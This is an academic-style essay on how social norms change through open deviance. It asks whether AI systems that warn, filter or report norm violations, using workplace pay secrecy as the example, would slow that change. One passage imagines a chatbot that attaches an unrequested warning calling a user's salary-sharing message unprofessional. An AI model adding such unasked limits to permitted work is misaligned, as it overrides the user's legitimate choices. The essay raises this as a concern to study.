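# Norm-enforcing AI and the role of deviance in changing social norms

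## Social norms, sanctions and the argument about AI enforcement

Social norms are the informal rules that tell members of a group how they ought to behave. For example, people wait their turn in a queue, return favours and, in many offices, avoid asking what a colleague earns. Norms last because people see one another following them and expect some unpleasantness if they stop. Norms can also change, and Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, give the examples of growing disapproval of smoking in public places and, in many countries, growing acceptance of same-sex marriage.

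On a common account, a social norm starts to change when a few people openly break the old rule. Others follow when they see that the rule-breakers suffer little for it, or discover that they agree with them. AI systems can affect this process because many of them now judge conduct. A chatbot may warn a user that a message sounds rude, a platform's software may hide a post, and a monitoring tool may flag an employee. Such systems can stop a good deal of harmful behaviour. The worry is that they would also stop the early breaches through which a group finds out that few of its members still want the rule, which would slow changes in norms.

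### What makes a rule a social norm

In *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2017) defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that most of the people who matter to them follow it (an empirical expectation) and that most of those people think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). The people who matter to someone are their reference network, and they need not live nearby. Bicchieri mentions a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years and killed his daughter there out of concern for the honour code of relatives and friends in his home village, rather than the opinion of his Italian neighbours.

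Here, a person "prefers" whatever she would choose all things considered, even if she likes the alternative better. One of Bicchieri's examples is a mother who beats her child because other parents around her beat theirs and would look down on her if she didn't, though she may hate doing it. So a group can keep up a norm that few of its members value.

Many regular behaviours are not social norms. People put up umbrellas when it rains and expect others to do the same, but that expectation isn't why they do it, so this is a habit, or a custom when a whole population shares it. Someone who tells the truth even among liars is acting on a personal moral conviction. A legal injunction comes from an authority, and a person can obey it whatever her neighbours do. Driving on the right is a convention because it depends only on what other people do. When the Swedish government moved traffic from the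 left to the right on 3 September 1967, the change went smoothly, presumably because no driver wanted to be the only one still on the left. Social norms are harder to change by announcement. Following them often goes against a person's own interest or taste, and she complies partly because she expects others to disapprove if she doesn't.

A rough way to tell a social norm from a moral conviction is to ask people what they would do if most of those around them behaved differently. One neighbour might give up a practice while another kept it, so the same practice may be a social norm for the first and a moral conviction for the second.

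### The norm against telling colleagues one's salary

The norm against discussing pay is a convenient example for the whole subject because it is familiar, the stakes are moderate and researchers have measured who follows it. *Pay talk in contemporary workplaces* (Denice, Rosenfeld and Sun, 2024) draws on 4,229 usable responses from full-time US employees surveyed in 2017, many of them again in 2018. In 36 percent of these responses, the employee reported talking with coworkers about pay. Even where the workplace allowed it, fewer than half of workers talked about pay, so employers' rules do not explain all of the silence. The paper also cites a case study in which over two thirds of workers thought it socially unacceptable to ask colleagues about their pay, and nearly nine in ten said they would feel uncomfortable asking.

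For many workers, this silence is probably a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, but answers like these do not show that it is conditional. An employee who values her privacy and would stay quiet even if everyone else in the office talked is acting from habit or conviction, though a coworker who is just as quiet may be following a norm. Denice and colleagues decline to treat the reluctance as a universal cultural norm and trace much of it to how workplaces set pay.

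Managers have a reason to maintain the norm. When employees do not know what others earn, they have less to bargain with and managers have more freedom in setting pay. In the survey, 36 percent of respondents said their employer discouraged talk about pay and 13 percent said their employer formally banned it. The odds that a worker discussed pay were roughly 38 percent lower where employers discouraged it and 55 percent lower where they banned it than where they permitted it (calculated from the regression coefficients, which adjust for age, occupation and other factors). Part of that gap may come from other differences between firms that ban pay talk and those that don't.

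A sanction is anything that makes people worse off for breaching a norm, such as a cold look from a colleague or a penalty in the employee handbook. Bicchieri recalls that when the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students to cut into queues at ticket counters, people reacted very negatively in more than half of the cases, with anything from dirty looks to shoves.

Deviance here means behaviour that breaks a current norm, whether that behaviour is good or bad. Deviance from salary secrecy rules is common. Nearly a third of the workers under such a rule told Denice and colleagues that they broke it. Some of this happens in private. Some of it is tolerated deviance, which others notice or could notice and leave unpunished, as when a manager overhears two engineers comparing offers and walks on. The difference matters for norm change because a private exchange informs only the people in it,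 while people who see a breach go unpunished learn something about how much force the rule still has.

Groups also have metanorms, which are shared expectations about who should sanction a violation and how. When someone talks about pay, a colleague might feel free to change the subject but think it shabby to tell the boss. Bicchieri's discussion of queues also illustrates metanorms, although she does not use the term there. If someone pays the person at the front to let him cut in, everyone behind loses a place and feels entitled to protest. If someone at the back pays the person at the front to swap places, nobody else loses a place, and people who dislike the deal mostly feel they have no right to complain.

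The salary norm could well change, and there are signs that it is already changing. In the survey, age was the only personal characteristic associated with talking about pay. Younger workers were more likely to talk about it and to break rules against doing so. Workers on bad terms with their managers also broke the rules more often. In the Fortune article *Gen Z wants to know what their coworkers earn*, Coacci (2025) described salary as less of a taboo for the youngest workers, based on a poll by Kickresume, which sells tools for writing CVs. In that poll, 18 percent of respondents felt comfortable talking about pay with coworkers, but only 8 percent felt annoyed when salaries came up.

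Those two figures are only weak evidence of pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people privately reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others support it. The poll is a vendor's own, and people may feel uncomfortable for reasons other than a fear of annoying someone, such as embarrassment at a low salary. Bicchieri makes a similar point about female genital cutting. In Burkina Faso in 2006, 72.5 percent of women had undergone it and 11.1 percent supported it, which looks like pluralistic ignorance. But the survey covered women's own attitudes and not their beliefs about other women's, so its results could not be used to distinguish women who misjudged their neighbours' views from women who knew those views and felt forced to go along.

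Laws have also been used to weaken the norm against discussing salaries, with uneven results. US employees have a federal right to discuss wages with coworkers, according to the National Labor Relations Board's *Your Right to Discuss Wages*, and more than a dozen states have added penalties for employers who forbid it. Yet informal pay secrecy rose after 2010 and offset a slight fall in formal bans, according to earlier work by the same researchers described in WashU's *Women are more likely to work under, and violate, pay secrecy policies* (2021). Underhill, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Pay secrecy bans and the sharing of salary information among US workers*, surveyed 2,369 US adults in 2021. Those in states that outlaw pay secrecy held more favourable views of sharing salary information and worried less about offending coworkers, but they shared it little or no more than people elsewhere.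 The researchers told randomly chosen participants in those states about the law, and these participants reported more comfort with asking about pay and a stronger intention to ask, though this does not show whether they later did.

A European directive on pay transparency bars employers from stopping workers disclosing their pay when they do so to enforce equal pay, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), reports that most missed the deadline and names Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta among the few with final legislation in force.

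### Three things a norm-enforcing AI may do

A norm-enforcing AI is a system that judges, discourages, filters, reports or punishes behaviour because that behaviour breaks a norm. These tasks are quite different from one another.

An AI system may advise or rebuke a user. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to help her write a message that tells her team her salary and invites them to share theirs. The chatbot returns a draft with a warning that such messages are unprofessional and may embarrass people. If she drops the idea, her colleagues never learn that she had it.

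AI may filter or rank what others see. Suppose an employee sends a message that breaks a norm, and the software that orders posts in the company's chat tool scores it as inappropriate and places it where few people will scroll. Most of the people whose expectations she might have shifted won't know that she broke the norm.

An AI system may instead detect conduct and report it to an authority. For example, a monitoring program scans a workplace chat, picks out the salary figures an employee has posted and sends her name to the personnel department. Her message may stay up for everyone to read, but she is now more likely to be sanctioned by someone with power over her. If the sanction is public, her colleagues learn both that she broke the rule and that she was punished for it. In the United States, such a program would help enforce a norm that has no legal backing.

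A developer could build any of these systems without wanting to censor anyone. The developer may have aimed only for appropriateness, meaning behaviour that fits what a community expects in a given context, and in many workplaces the community expects people not to discuss pay.

### The argument

The case for thinking that such systems would slow norm change runs as follows.

1. Norms often change because people openly violate and contest them.
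2. AI enforcement makes violations rarer, or less visible to the people who would have learned from them.
3. Nothing else offsets the loss.

If all of this is true, norm change slows. That conclusion is neutral, since a slower rate of change protects good norms as well as bad ones. A further premise turns it into a complaint:

4. Some of the change lost would have been moral improvement.

These claims differ in kind, and evidence for one may do nothing for the next.

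Premise 1 depends much on the word "often". Historical cases can show that open violation came before a change, but historians remember the violators who won better than those who were punished. Experiments give better evidence about cause. Andrighetto and Vriens describe studies that plant a committed minority in a group, vary its size and watch whether the rest follow. The talk of thresholds and cascades comes from these studies. They also warn that this work mostly concerns conventions, for which empirical expectations suffice, and that laboratory groups are small and short-lived. One online experiment that they single out for its length ran for thirty days. The most direct evidence would come from measuring both kinds of expectation in a real group before, during and after some members begin to break a norm.

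Premise 2 is a claim about AI systems in use. Testing it requires measuring how often people break the norm and how many people in their reference network find out. A firm that installed a chat filter could compare the months before and after, ideally against a similar firm that had not installed one. Counting messages would not be enough, because employees may talk about pay at lunch or on their own phones instead. A survey would have to ask them whether they talk about pay and whether they think their colleagues do.

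The offsets in premise 3 could have several sources. Laws change, and sudden events can overturn a norm, as the pandemic did with the handshake. People driven out of one channel may find another, and an AI system might itself tell users accurately what their peers think. Andrighetto and Vriens accept that legislation and shocks sometimes set off norm change, but they add that top-down measures themselves result from shifting attitudes and growing social pressure. How far a new law can replace open deviance therefore depends partly on whether the law would have come about without that deviance. Comparisons between places with and without AI enforcement would help here, as would agent-based models, which simulate many artificial individuals reacting to one another. The modeller can switch enforcement on and off while keeping everything else the same, but the result depends on the rules the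 modeller wrote for those individuals.

Settling premise 4 requires a moral standard as well as a record of which norms fell, who they had made worse off, and who was made worse off by what replaced them. Bicchieri's examples show that this record is likely to be mixed, since some norms, like the one against jumping a queue, stop people from making others worse off, and some, like child marriage, do not. The evidence on the salary norm is also mixed. Denice and colleagues cite research that links pay transparency to smaller gender pay gaps, and other research in which managers bargain harder once pay is relatively transparent.

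## How open violation unseats a norm

In an office of a hundred people, nobody might talk about pay, although many privately wish they could. If the silence is a social norm, it will last until enough of them expect their colleagues to talk about pay and not to mind when others do. Bicchieri and Funcke (2018), in *Norm Change*, describe the usual order of events. Breaking an established norm has negative consequences for the violator, so at first only a few people do it, and empirical expectations change slowly as others notice the violations. Once the number of violators passes a tipping point, behaviour changes in a cascade, and people then abandon their normative expectations as well.

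### From private doubt to a new norm

The process starts with private doubt, but doubt alone changes very little. Bicchieri points out that people's general attitudes correlate weakly, if at all, with what they do, and that their beliefs about what others approve of matter more. A worker who finds pay secrecy silly will usually keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues take it seriously.

A person who follows a norm may be mistaken about what others think. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Cristina Bicchieri on Social Norms and the Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri describes students in a hard lecture who see no raised hands. Each student knows that embarrassment is keeping her own hand down, but concludes that everyone else has understood. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) discuss a well-known study of such pluralistic ignorance, in which the psychologists Prentice and Miller found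 that college students were less comfortable with drinking than they believed other students to be.

The economist Timur Kuran's term "preference falsification" means something slightly different, misrepresenting one's wishes because of social pressure. The two often go together, since people who hide their views mislead their neighbours about what is popular. But preference falsification can also occur alone, as when two colleagues each know that the other dislikes pay secrecy and still say nothing in front of a manager.

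Suppose an engineer then breaks the norm openly by posting her salary in the team's chat. If her manager reprimands her, her colleagues learn that talking about pay is still dangerous. If nobody does anything, they learn that at least one person talks about pay and that she suffered little for doing so. They learn less about whether others approve, because some may have disliked the message and been too polite to object.

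One breach may not change anyone's expectations. *A Handbook for Social Change*, Hlobil's (2017) review of Bicchieri's book, describes three ways people may respond to behaviour that doesn't fit their picture of how things are done. They may revise the picture gradually as exceptions accumulate, revise it at once after a few striking ones, or keep it and put the exceptions in a separate category. A steady flow of exceptions generally works best for changing the picture, and putting exceptions in a separate category often hinders change. The engineer's colleagues, for example, might decide that she can safely be frank because she is about to leave, and go on expecting silence from everyone else.

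If the breaches continue, more people join in, and each person who does makes it safer for the next. Andrighetto and Vriens think that the early deviators act on their own convictions, while most who follow after the tipping point do so because they now expect different things of other people. Their views about what is right may not have changed. Some people in the office, for example, might start to talk about pay while still finding it distasteful.

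The new behaviour can then become a norm with its own sanctions. Naked Capitalism's *Social tipping points and forecasting norms changes* (2021) describes how the social penalty for a new behaviour shrinks when the group behind it is large and visible, and eventually shifts to those who don't adopt it. In the office, someone who refused to name her salary might be suspected of hiding an unfair advantage. This shift isn't automatic, though. On Bicchieri's account, as Hlobil reports it, people abandoning a norm first stop expecting others to follow it. People creating one first decide together to change and introduce sanctions, then come to believe that others think they should comply, and only then expect others to comply. An office could therefore lose its norm of silence without ever acquiring a norm of disclosure.

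### A hundred people and their thresholds

How far violations of a norm spread depends on how willingness to join in varies across the group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person finds acting worthwhile. His main example is a riot, in which the chance of arrest falls as more people join, but he meant the model to cover any choice between two options whose advantages or drawbacks depend on how many others choose them. For strikes, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, an employee on probation would probably need to see more colleagues mention their pay than a senior employee would before mentioning her own.

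If the hundred people in the office have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 names her salary without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then names hers, the person with threshold 2 follows those two, and this continues until all hundred have named their salaries.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still talks, but nobody is willing to be second, so only one person breaks the norm. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and a survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the two offices. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A visitor to the second office, for example, would probably think, wrongly, that nearly everyone there was happy with the silence.

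A sanction raises thresholds because it makes acting less appealing. Suppose the employer announces a mild penalty, and everyone now needs one more person to talk before they will. The thresholds then run from 1 to 100. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts, even though almost all of them would talk if enough others did. If one newcomer talked regardless, all hundred would follow.

A small sanction also does far more to protect a norm when it deters someone who would have violated it early. If it raises only the threshold of the person at 1, to 2, one person talks. If it raises only the threshold of the person at 60, to 61, sixty people talk before the run stops, and the norm of silence is seriously weakened.

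Granovetter put the general case in one equation. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share that has acted by time t. Everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) will have acted by the next round, so r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. He also considered a hundred people whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, his equation gives about four people acting. With a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone acts. The average threshold is the same in both groups, but the second has a few more people with very low thresholds.

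Real groups are probably less brittle than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to small changes in a group's make-up. For example, if the person with threshold 2 sometimes speaks up on a whim, the cascade can continue even if nobody has threshold 1.

Granovetter also took people's preferences as given. Alger and Bayer (2024), in *Norms and norm change*, derive each person's threshold from her preferences, including moral ones, and from her beliefs about the material benefits. In their version, a change in her preferences or beliefs can make her readier to act even if nobody else has changed their behavior.

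### Who goes first

Bicchieri and Funcke call people who are early to abandon a norm "trendsetters". People are more likely to be trendsetters if they have little attachment to the norm, see little risk in breaking it, aren't much bothered by risk in general, and are used to making up their own minds. Hlobil, citing Bicchieri's book, adds that trendsetters tend to believe they can accomplish what they set out to do. In Granovetter's model, these traits give a person a low threshold.

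A trendsetter doesn't have to want the norm to change. Andrighetto and Vriens have in mind people who believe strongly in the new norm, but an employee who has already accepted another job can break the silence out of indifference. Her example may influence her colleagues less, since she is risking less than they would.

According to Hlobil, trendsetters tend to be at the periphery of their social networks. A person with few ties has fewer people to offend, but fewer people see what she does. Bicchieri and Funcke ran simulations based on a real network to find out how much this matters. They report in Mack's *Changing Social Norms* (2018), an issue of the journal *Social Research*, that a trendsetter can enable change from the centre or from the periphery. The positions of the other people with little attachment to the norm also matter. The engineer's message has no effect if the only colleague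 with a threshold of 1 works in another building and never hears of it.

It is less clear how well such models predict change outside a simulation. In *Revising Rules, Shifting Schemas*, Bruner and Muldoon credit Bicchieri's approach with inspiring many successful interventions, but think parts of it are not developed enough to predict which strategy for changing a norm will work best.

### Hidden preferences, campaigners and states

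Kuran used preference falsification to explain why upheavals such as the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Each person weighs what she privately wants against the penalties for showing it, which shrink as open opposition grows. Because people conceal what they want, neither the government nor its opponents can tell how close the society is to an upheaval.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a similar account, with a larger role for norm entrepreneurs, people who campaign openly to replace a norm. In "Social Norms and Social Roles" (1996), he argued that they can signal their own commitment, build coalitions and make defiance seem less risky. If they succeed, others join them until people disapprove of those who keep to the old norm. An essay in Mack's collection adds that weakening a norm can lead people to form new preferences as well as reveal those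 they already had.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) studied norms among states, such as women's suffrage and the laws of war, and divided the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the norm. In the second, the norm cascades as other states adopt it, partly to gain legitimacy and esteem. In the third, people internalise the norm and follow it without much thought. They thought a cascade rarely began before about a third of states had adopted the norm, and that which states had adopted it also mattered.

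These accounts disagree about what happens in a cascade. For Kuran, people mostly stop hiding what they already wanted, so a few tolerated breaches might be enough to start one. For Finnemore and Sikkink, persuasion comes first, and somebody has to change what others want before support starts to grow. The accounts also differ about how the process ends. Once people have fully internalised a norm, they follow it whatever they expect of others, so in Bicchieri's terms it is no longer a social norm but a habit or a moral conviction.

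Still, campaigning and violation often go together. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that activists who challenge a standard of appropriate behaviour may have to behave inappropriately on purpose, as suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

### An experiment with committed minorities

To isolate the effect of open deviation, Centola, Becker and colleagues varied the number of deviators (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, every player met a random partner from the group, and both saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and paid a penalty if they didn't. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's. Every group quickly settled on a single name.

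The researchers then introduced confederates who kept using a different name. They ran five trials, each with one group made up of less than 25 percent confederates and another made up of 25 to 31 percent. In the groups with fewer confederates, an average of only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with more confederates, between 72 and 100 percent of the other players adopted it. In one trial, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

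This is good evidence that a minority of deviators can cause a group to switch, since little else differed between the groups. It is weaker evidence for the 25 percent figure, because the largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, with nothing tried in between. Centola and colleagues do not expect the figure to be universal. In their theoretical model, players choose the name that should earn them the most given their recent interactions, and a smaller minority is enough when players have shorter memories. Andrighetto and Vriens collect estimates from other models that range from 3 to 40 percent.

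The names were also a convention rather than a social norm. Nobody had a reason to think one name was morally better, and a mismatch cost money whichever name a player had chosen. People who break a real social norm may also face anger. Centola and colleagues added a bias towards the established name to their model and found that the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but preferring the old name is different from being ready to punish people who use another. Their experiment also connected every player to every other, so it could not test whether a deviator's position in a network matters.

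The confederates also had the advantage of never giving up. Centola told Scientific American, in *The 25% Revolution*, that a minority of 24 percent sees very little effect, which can dishearten people trying to bring about change. They cannot know that they are just short of the critical mass, and some of them quit.

### Correcting beliefs in Saudi Arabia

Expectations can also change before anyone has broken the norm in public. Under Saudi Arabia's custom of guardianship, husbands typically have the final word on whether their wives work. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh in small sessions. They asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and paid for accurate guesses about how many others in the session had agreed. About 87 percent agreed, but most men guessed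 too low. The men underestimated support even among people from their own social setting, such as their neighbours.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. About four months later, roughly 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives, and more of them had been to an interview. The number who had such a job had not clearly risen. In a separate experiment with a local company, Bursztyn and colleagues told some women how much support there really was, and these women were more likely to switch from temporary work at home to a job outside it.

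So accurate information about other people's opinions changed behaviour without anyone having to break the norm publicly first. It worked because most of the men already approved of women working. If most had opposed it, the men who approved would have learned that they really were in the minority. People also have to believe the figure they are given. In the podcast interview, Bicchieri says that government campaigns against practices such as child marriage often fail because people wonder what the government stands to gain.

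The setting was also favourable. The American Economic Association's *Gender roles and misperceptions* (2020) notes that Saudi women were gaining new legal freedoms in these years, including the right to drive in 2018, while much of the social pressure on them remained. The men's support may also have been shallower than their answers to a single question could show. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students at King Saud University, who also underestimated support for women's work, but whose answers about its effects on the family followed a markedly different pattern.

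### Law, incentives, persuasion and new generations

Governments can ban a practice before most people have turned against it. One contributor to Mack's collection reviews the evidence on corporal punishment and finds that bans can speed up changes in attitudes and practice, even in countries where large majorities support hitting children. Attitudes and practice seem to change most where governments also run public education campaigns. The US state bans on pay secrecy that Underhill and colleagues studied are less encouraging.

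Private interests can change a norm without any campaign. Another essay in the collection explains the norm against smoking near others as a by-product of people pursuing their own interests. Competition between groups can also change norms this way. In the interview, Bicchieri cites the economic historian Avner Greif's comparison of Maghribi and Genoese merchants. Both groups flourished for a time, but as their markets grew, the Genoese did much better because their rules happened to suit wider trade.

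If people can be persuaded to change together, no one has to go first. Mack's collection includes a comparison of organised efforts to do this, such as those against foot binding in China and female genital cutting in parts of Africa. Its maxims are that enough people must believe that enough others are changing, and that "seeing is believing". The second suggests that a decision made at a meeting will hold only if people can then see their neighbours keeping to it.

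The people seen breaking a norm can be fictional. Hlobil retells Bicchieri's example of the radio soap opera *Tinka Tinka Sukh*, which led some Indian villages to give up dowry. Such characters are most effective when they resemble the audience in most other respects, and when listeners know that the people who matter to them are listening too.

Bicchieri also gives soap operas with likeable gay characters much of the credit for the acceptance of same-sex couples. This is hard to verify because real people were making their views visible at the same time. In 2013, for example, many Americans used red equal signs to signal support for same-sex marriage, as Naked Capitalism mentions.

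A norm can also fade as the people who hold it die and younger people don't take it up. An essay in Mack's collection uses forty years of US survey data on tolerance for unpopular speech. Tolerance for racist speech has been flat in the general public since the mid-1970s but has declined sharply in younger cohorts, as well as among liberals and college graduates. If the younger cohorts keep their views, the norm will shift further as they replace their elders. Replacement doesn't explain why the cohorts came to differ, which the essay attributes to successful efforts to present hate speech as contrary to equality.

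### How far violation is necessary

Naked Capitalism states the strongest form of premise 1, that for a norm to change, there "needs to be a social wave of individuals" moving against the status quo. The evidence better fits Bicchieri and Funcke's weaker claim that norms may change in many ways and that first movers can have a major influence.

A group hasn't dropped a norm until its members stop following it, so violation is always part of the outcome. But the change does not always need someone to break the norm openly while it is still in force, and at some risk, so that others can learn from what happens to her. The Saudi husbands did not need such a person, and neither do parents who stop hitting their children after a ban. The husbands got their reasons to act differently from a survey, and the parents get theirs from a law.

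Each of these substitutes has its own requirements. A survey like the one in Riyadh needs a majority that already rejects the norm and a source that people trust. A ban needs a willing legislature, which may itself have been responding to people who broke the norm. Generational replacement takes decades. Open violation requires much less, since one person with a low threshold can begin without permission or funding. It probably matters most where an authority benefits from the norm and doesn't want to know how popular it is, as in a firm that discourages talk about pay and would never survey its staff about it. Open violation can also reach people who don't yet object to the norm. A worker who has never minded pay secrecy may start to mind once a colleague's message shows that she earns less for the same job.

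However, violating a norm is often not enough to change it. In five of Centola's groups, a minority of up to 21 percent broke the convention round after round, and the few players they won over all went back to the old name.

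## How sanctions prolong a norm

The minorities in the face-naming experiment failed even though no one scolded them or reported them to a manager. People who break a real norm often face both. Such sanctions can keep a norm going long after most of the group has stopped wanting it.

### Punishment can support almost any rule

Suppose an employee in an office of ten would gain $1,000 a year by talking about pay, because she could bargain better. If she talks, each of her nine colleagues will snub her, and she would pay $180 a year to avoid each snub. Avoiding all nine snubs is worth $1,620 a year to her, more than she would gain by talking, so she keeps quiet. She would make the same calculation if the rule were to wear a green tie or to help clean the kitchen, because her choice depends on the size of the penalty, whether or not the rule does anyone any good.

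In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) modelled a population in which the most successful strategies spread. They proved that severe enough punishment can stabilise any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not it benefits the group.

It is hard to explain who does the punishing. Snubbing a colleague is unpleasant, so each employee would rather leave it to someone else. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), people who punish provide a public good, and people who comply but never punish can exploit them. Some people will punish anyway if they gain more from it than they lose, but punishment then never becomes very common. In the office, perhaps only the manager would punish anyone.

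Boyd and Richerson's answer is a metanorm under which people also punish anyone who fails to punish. Even a reluctant employee then has a reason to join in the snubbing. Keeping up the punishment takes little effort once everyone complies, because there is hardly anyone to snub. Under some honour codes, for example, a student who fails to report a cheat is guilty too, and so is a student who fails to report someone who tolerated the cheating.

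Real people may need less pressure to punish than this. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, note that people punish those who don't cooperate even in one-off encounters, where they can't expect to gain later.

The theorem shows that a bad norm can last once everyone enforces it, but not that bad norms are likely to arise. If people can leave, punishment may be able to uphold only norms that make them better off, since anyone a norm makes worse off can walk away from the people who enforce it.

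### Punishing breaches of a norm one dislikes

Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, suggest that when people enforce a norm they wish would go away, they do it to look sincere. Someone who complies only out of fear worries that others can tell, and she can pass for a true believer by criticising a deviator. The researchers call this false enforcement.

To see whether false enforcement could spread, they simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five were true believers who always followed the norm. The other 995 privately opposed it, though not very strongly. The pressure on each opponent is the share of her neighbours who press for compliance minus the share who press for deviance. She complies if this pressure exceeds the strength of her conviction, which is between 0 and 0.38. If it exceeds her conviction by more than 0.125, which represents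 the burden of enforcing, she also presses her neighbours to comply. For example, if three of her eight neighbours press for compliance and none for deviance, the pressure is 0.375, and she becomes an enforcer if her conviction is below 0.25. About two thirds of the opponents have convictions that weak.

When the five believers lived next to one another, they set off a cascade, and almost everyone ended up following and enforcing a norm that 99.5 percent of the population had opposed. Adding five equally stubborn opponents did not stop it. But the cascade never started if the believers were scattered, or if everyone could see everyone else. It also failed when random long-distance ties replaced more than about a tenth of the local ones. In each of these cases, people had a fairly accurate picture of how little support the norm had.

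In another version of the model, people who enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it, and the norm then collapsed because it had depended on enforcers who didn't. The converts no longer needed to prove their sincerity, so they stopped pressing their neighbours. The remaining opponents felt less pressure and stopped complying, until two thirds of the population refused to follow the norm. Centola and colleagues stress that this is only one way to model social pressure, and that they knew of no empirical study that clearly favoured it over the alternatives.

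Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested whether real people behave like this. They gave 52 students three cups of non-alcoholic wine to grade, all from the same bottle but one with vinegar added. Before grading, each student saw the grades of four other tasters, whom the computer had invented. They praised one of the two identical wines and ranked the other below the one with vinegar. A fifth invented taster, who came after the student, gave the two identical wines the same grade. Just over half of the students followed the majority in grading one of the identical wines below the other.

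The students then graded one another's skill at tasting. Those who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter below the rest when the grades were public, but above the rest when they were private.

A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a deliberately nonsensical essay, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. Students who graded it in private gave it between a C and a D on average. Those who graded it in public, after four invented readers had praised it, gave it nearly a B. Students who had praised it were again harder on a dissenter in public than in private.

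The tactic also seems to work. In a third experiment, students read about someone who had praised the essay in a group discussion, and guessed what he had written about it in confidence beforehand. They put his private opinion at 7.7 out of 10 if they heard that he had also given a critic of the essay a low mark for competence, and at 6.3 if they heard that he had marked the critic no lower than anyone else.

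A rebuke can mislead everyone who sees it. When an engineer posts her salary and a colleague calls it unprofessional, the rest of the team will probably assume he supports the norm against sharing pay, even if he is only protecting himself.

In these experiments, students lost nothing by criticising the dissenter, and Willer and colleagues expect that people would criticise less if they had something to lose. They also inferred private opinions by comparing groups of students, so they couldn't show that any particular student had criticised a view she held. And people have to be somewhat unsure of their own judgement before they go along with the majority. In a pilot, the invented majority praised the wine with the vinegar in it, and the students disagreed. An employee who is certain that pay secrecy harms her may be just as unlikely to enforce it.

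### How long a group waits for enough deviators

In the office of ten, the norm against talking about pay survives until four people break it together. An employee who talks alone faces nine snubs. If three colleagues already talk, the remaining six snubs would cost her $1,080, more than the $1,000 she would gain, so she keeps quiet. If four already talk, the remaining five snubs would cost her $900, so she starts talking too.

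The economist Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, published evolutionary models of this kind of situation in 1993. In these models, people usually do whatever is best for them given what others did recently, but occasionally do something else, by mistake or as an experiment. When only a few people deviate, conforming is still their best choice, so they go back to it, but if enough deviate at once, the new behaviour becomes the best choice for everyone else and the group switches.

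Suppose k people have to deviate in the same period, and each does so independently with a small probability e. The chance that a particular set of k people all deviate is e multiplied by itself k times, so the expected wait grows roughly as 1/eᵏ. In a group of ten that needs at least four deviators, the exact chance of a switch in any period is

P = Σ (from j = 4 to 10) C(10, j) eʲ (1 − e)¹⁰⁻ʲ

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of ten. The average wait is 1/P. If each person deviates in 10 percent of periods, the wait is about 78 periods. At 5 percent it is about 970, and at 1 percent about 500,000. If a period is a week, these waits come to a year and a half, nearly 19 years and about 9,600 years.

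Halving the rate of deviance from 10 to 5 percent makes the norm last about twelve times as long. If the office worked like the model, a chat filter that deterred half the breaches would have this effect. Harsher sanctions can also increase the number of deviators needed to change the norm. At a 5 percent rate, requiring five deviators instead of four raises the average wait from 970 periods to about 15,700.

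However, these enormous numbers depend on assumptions that real groups often break. One is that people deviate independently. If four colleagues agree to talk about pay on the same day, and there is a 5 percent chance in any week that they go through with it, the average wait is 20 weeks. This is one reason norm entrepreneurs, who bring people together, can achieve more than the same number of isolated rule-breakers.

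The model also assumes that everyone responds to the whole group. Suppose instead that the ten employees sit in two corners of five, and that two talkers are enough to win over the rest of their corner. At a 5 percent rate, one corner will switch after about 22 periods on average. Its five talkers are then enough to win over the other corner, whose members need to see only four. Local ties help people escape an unpopular norm here, although they helped one spread in the simulation by Centola, Willer and Macy.

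Payoffs can also change. If the gain from talking about pay rose from $1,000 to $1,100, three deviators would be enough, and the average wait at a 5 percent rate would fall from 970 periods to 87. But better payoffs do not always start a change. Alger and Bayer model a group in which nobody contributes to a common project, then make contributing worthwhile enough that everyone with a certain kind of moral concern thinks it is right. Even if the whole group agrees, behaviour changes only if some people are now willing to contribute regardless of what the others do.

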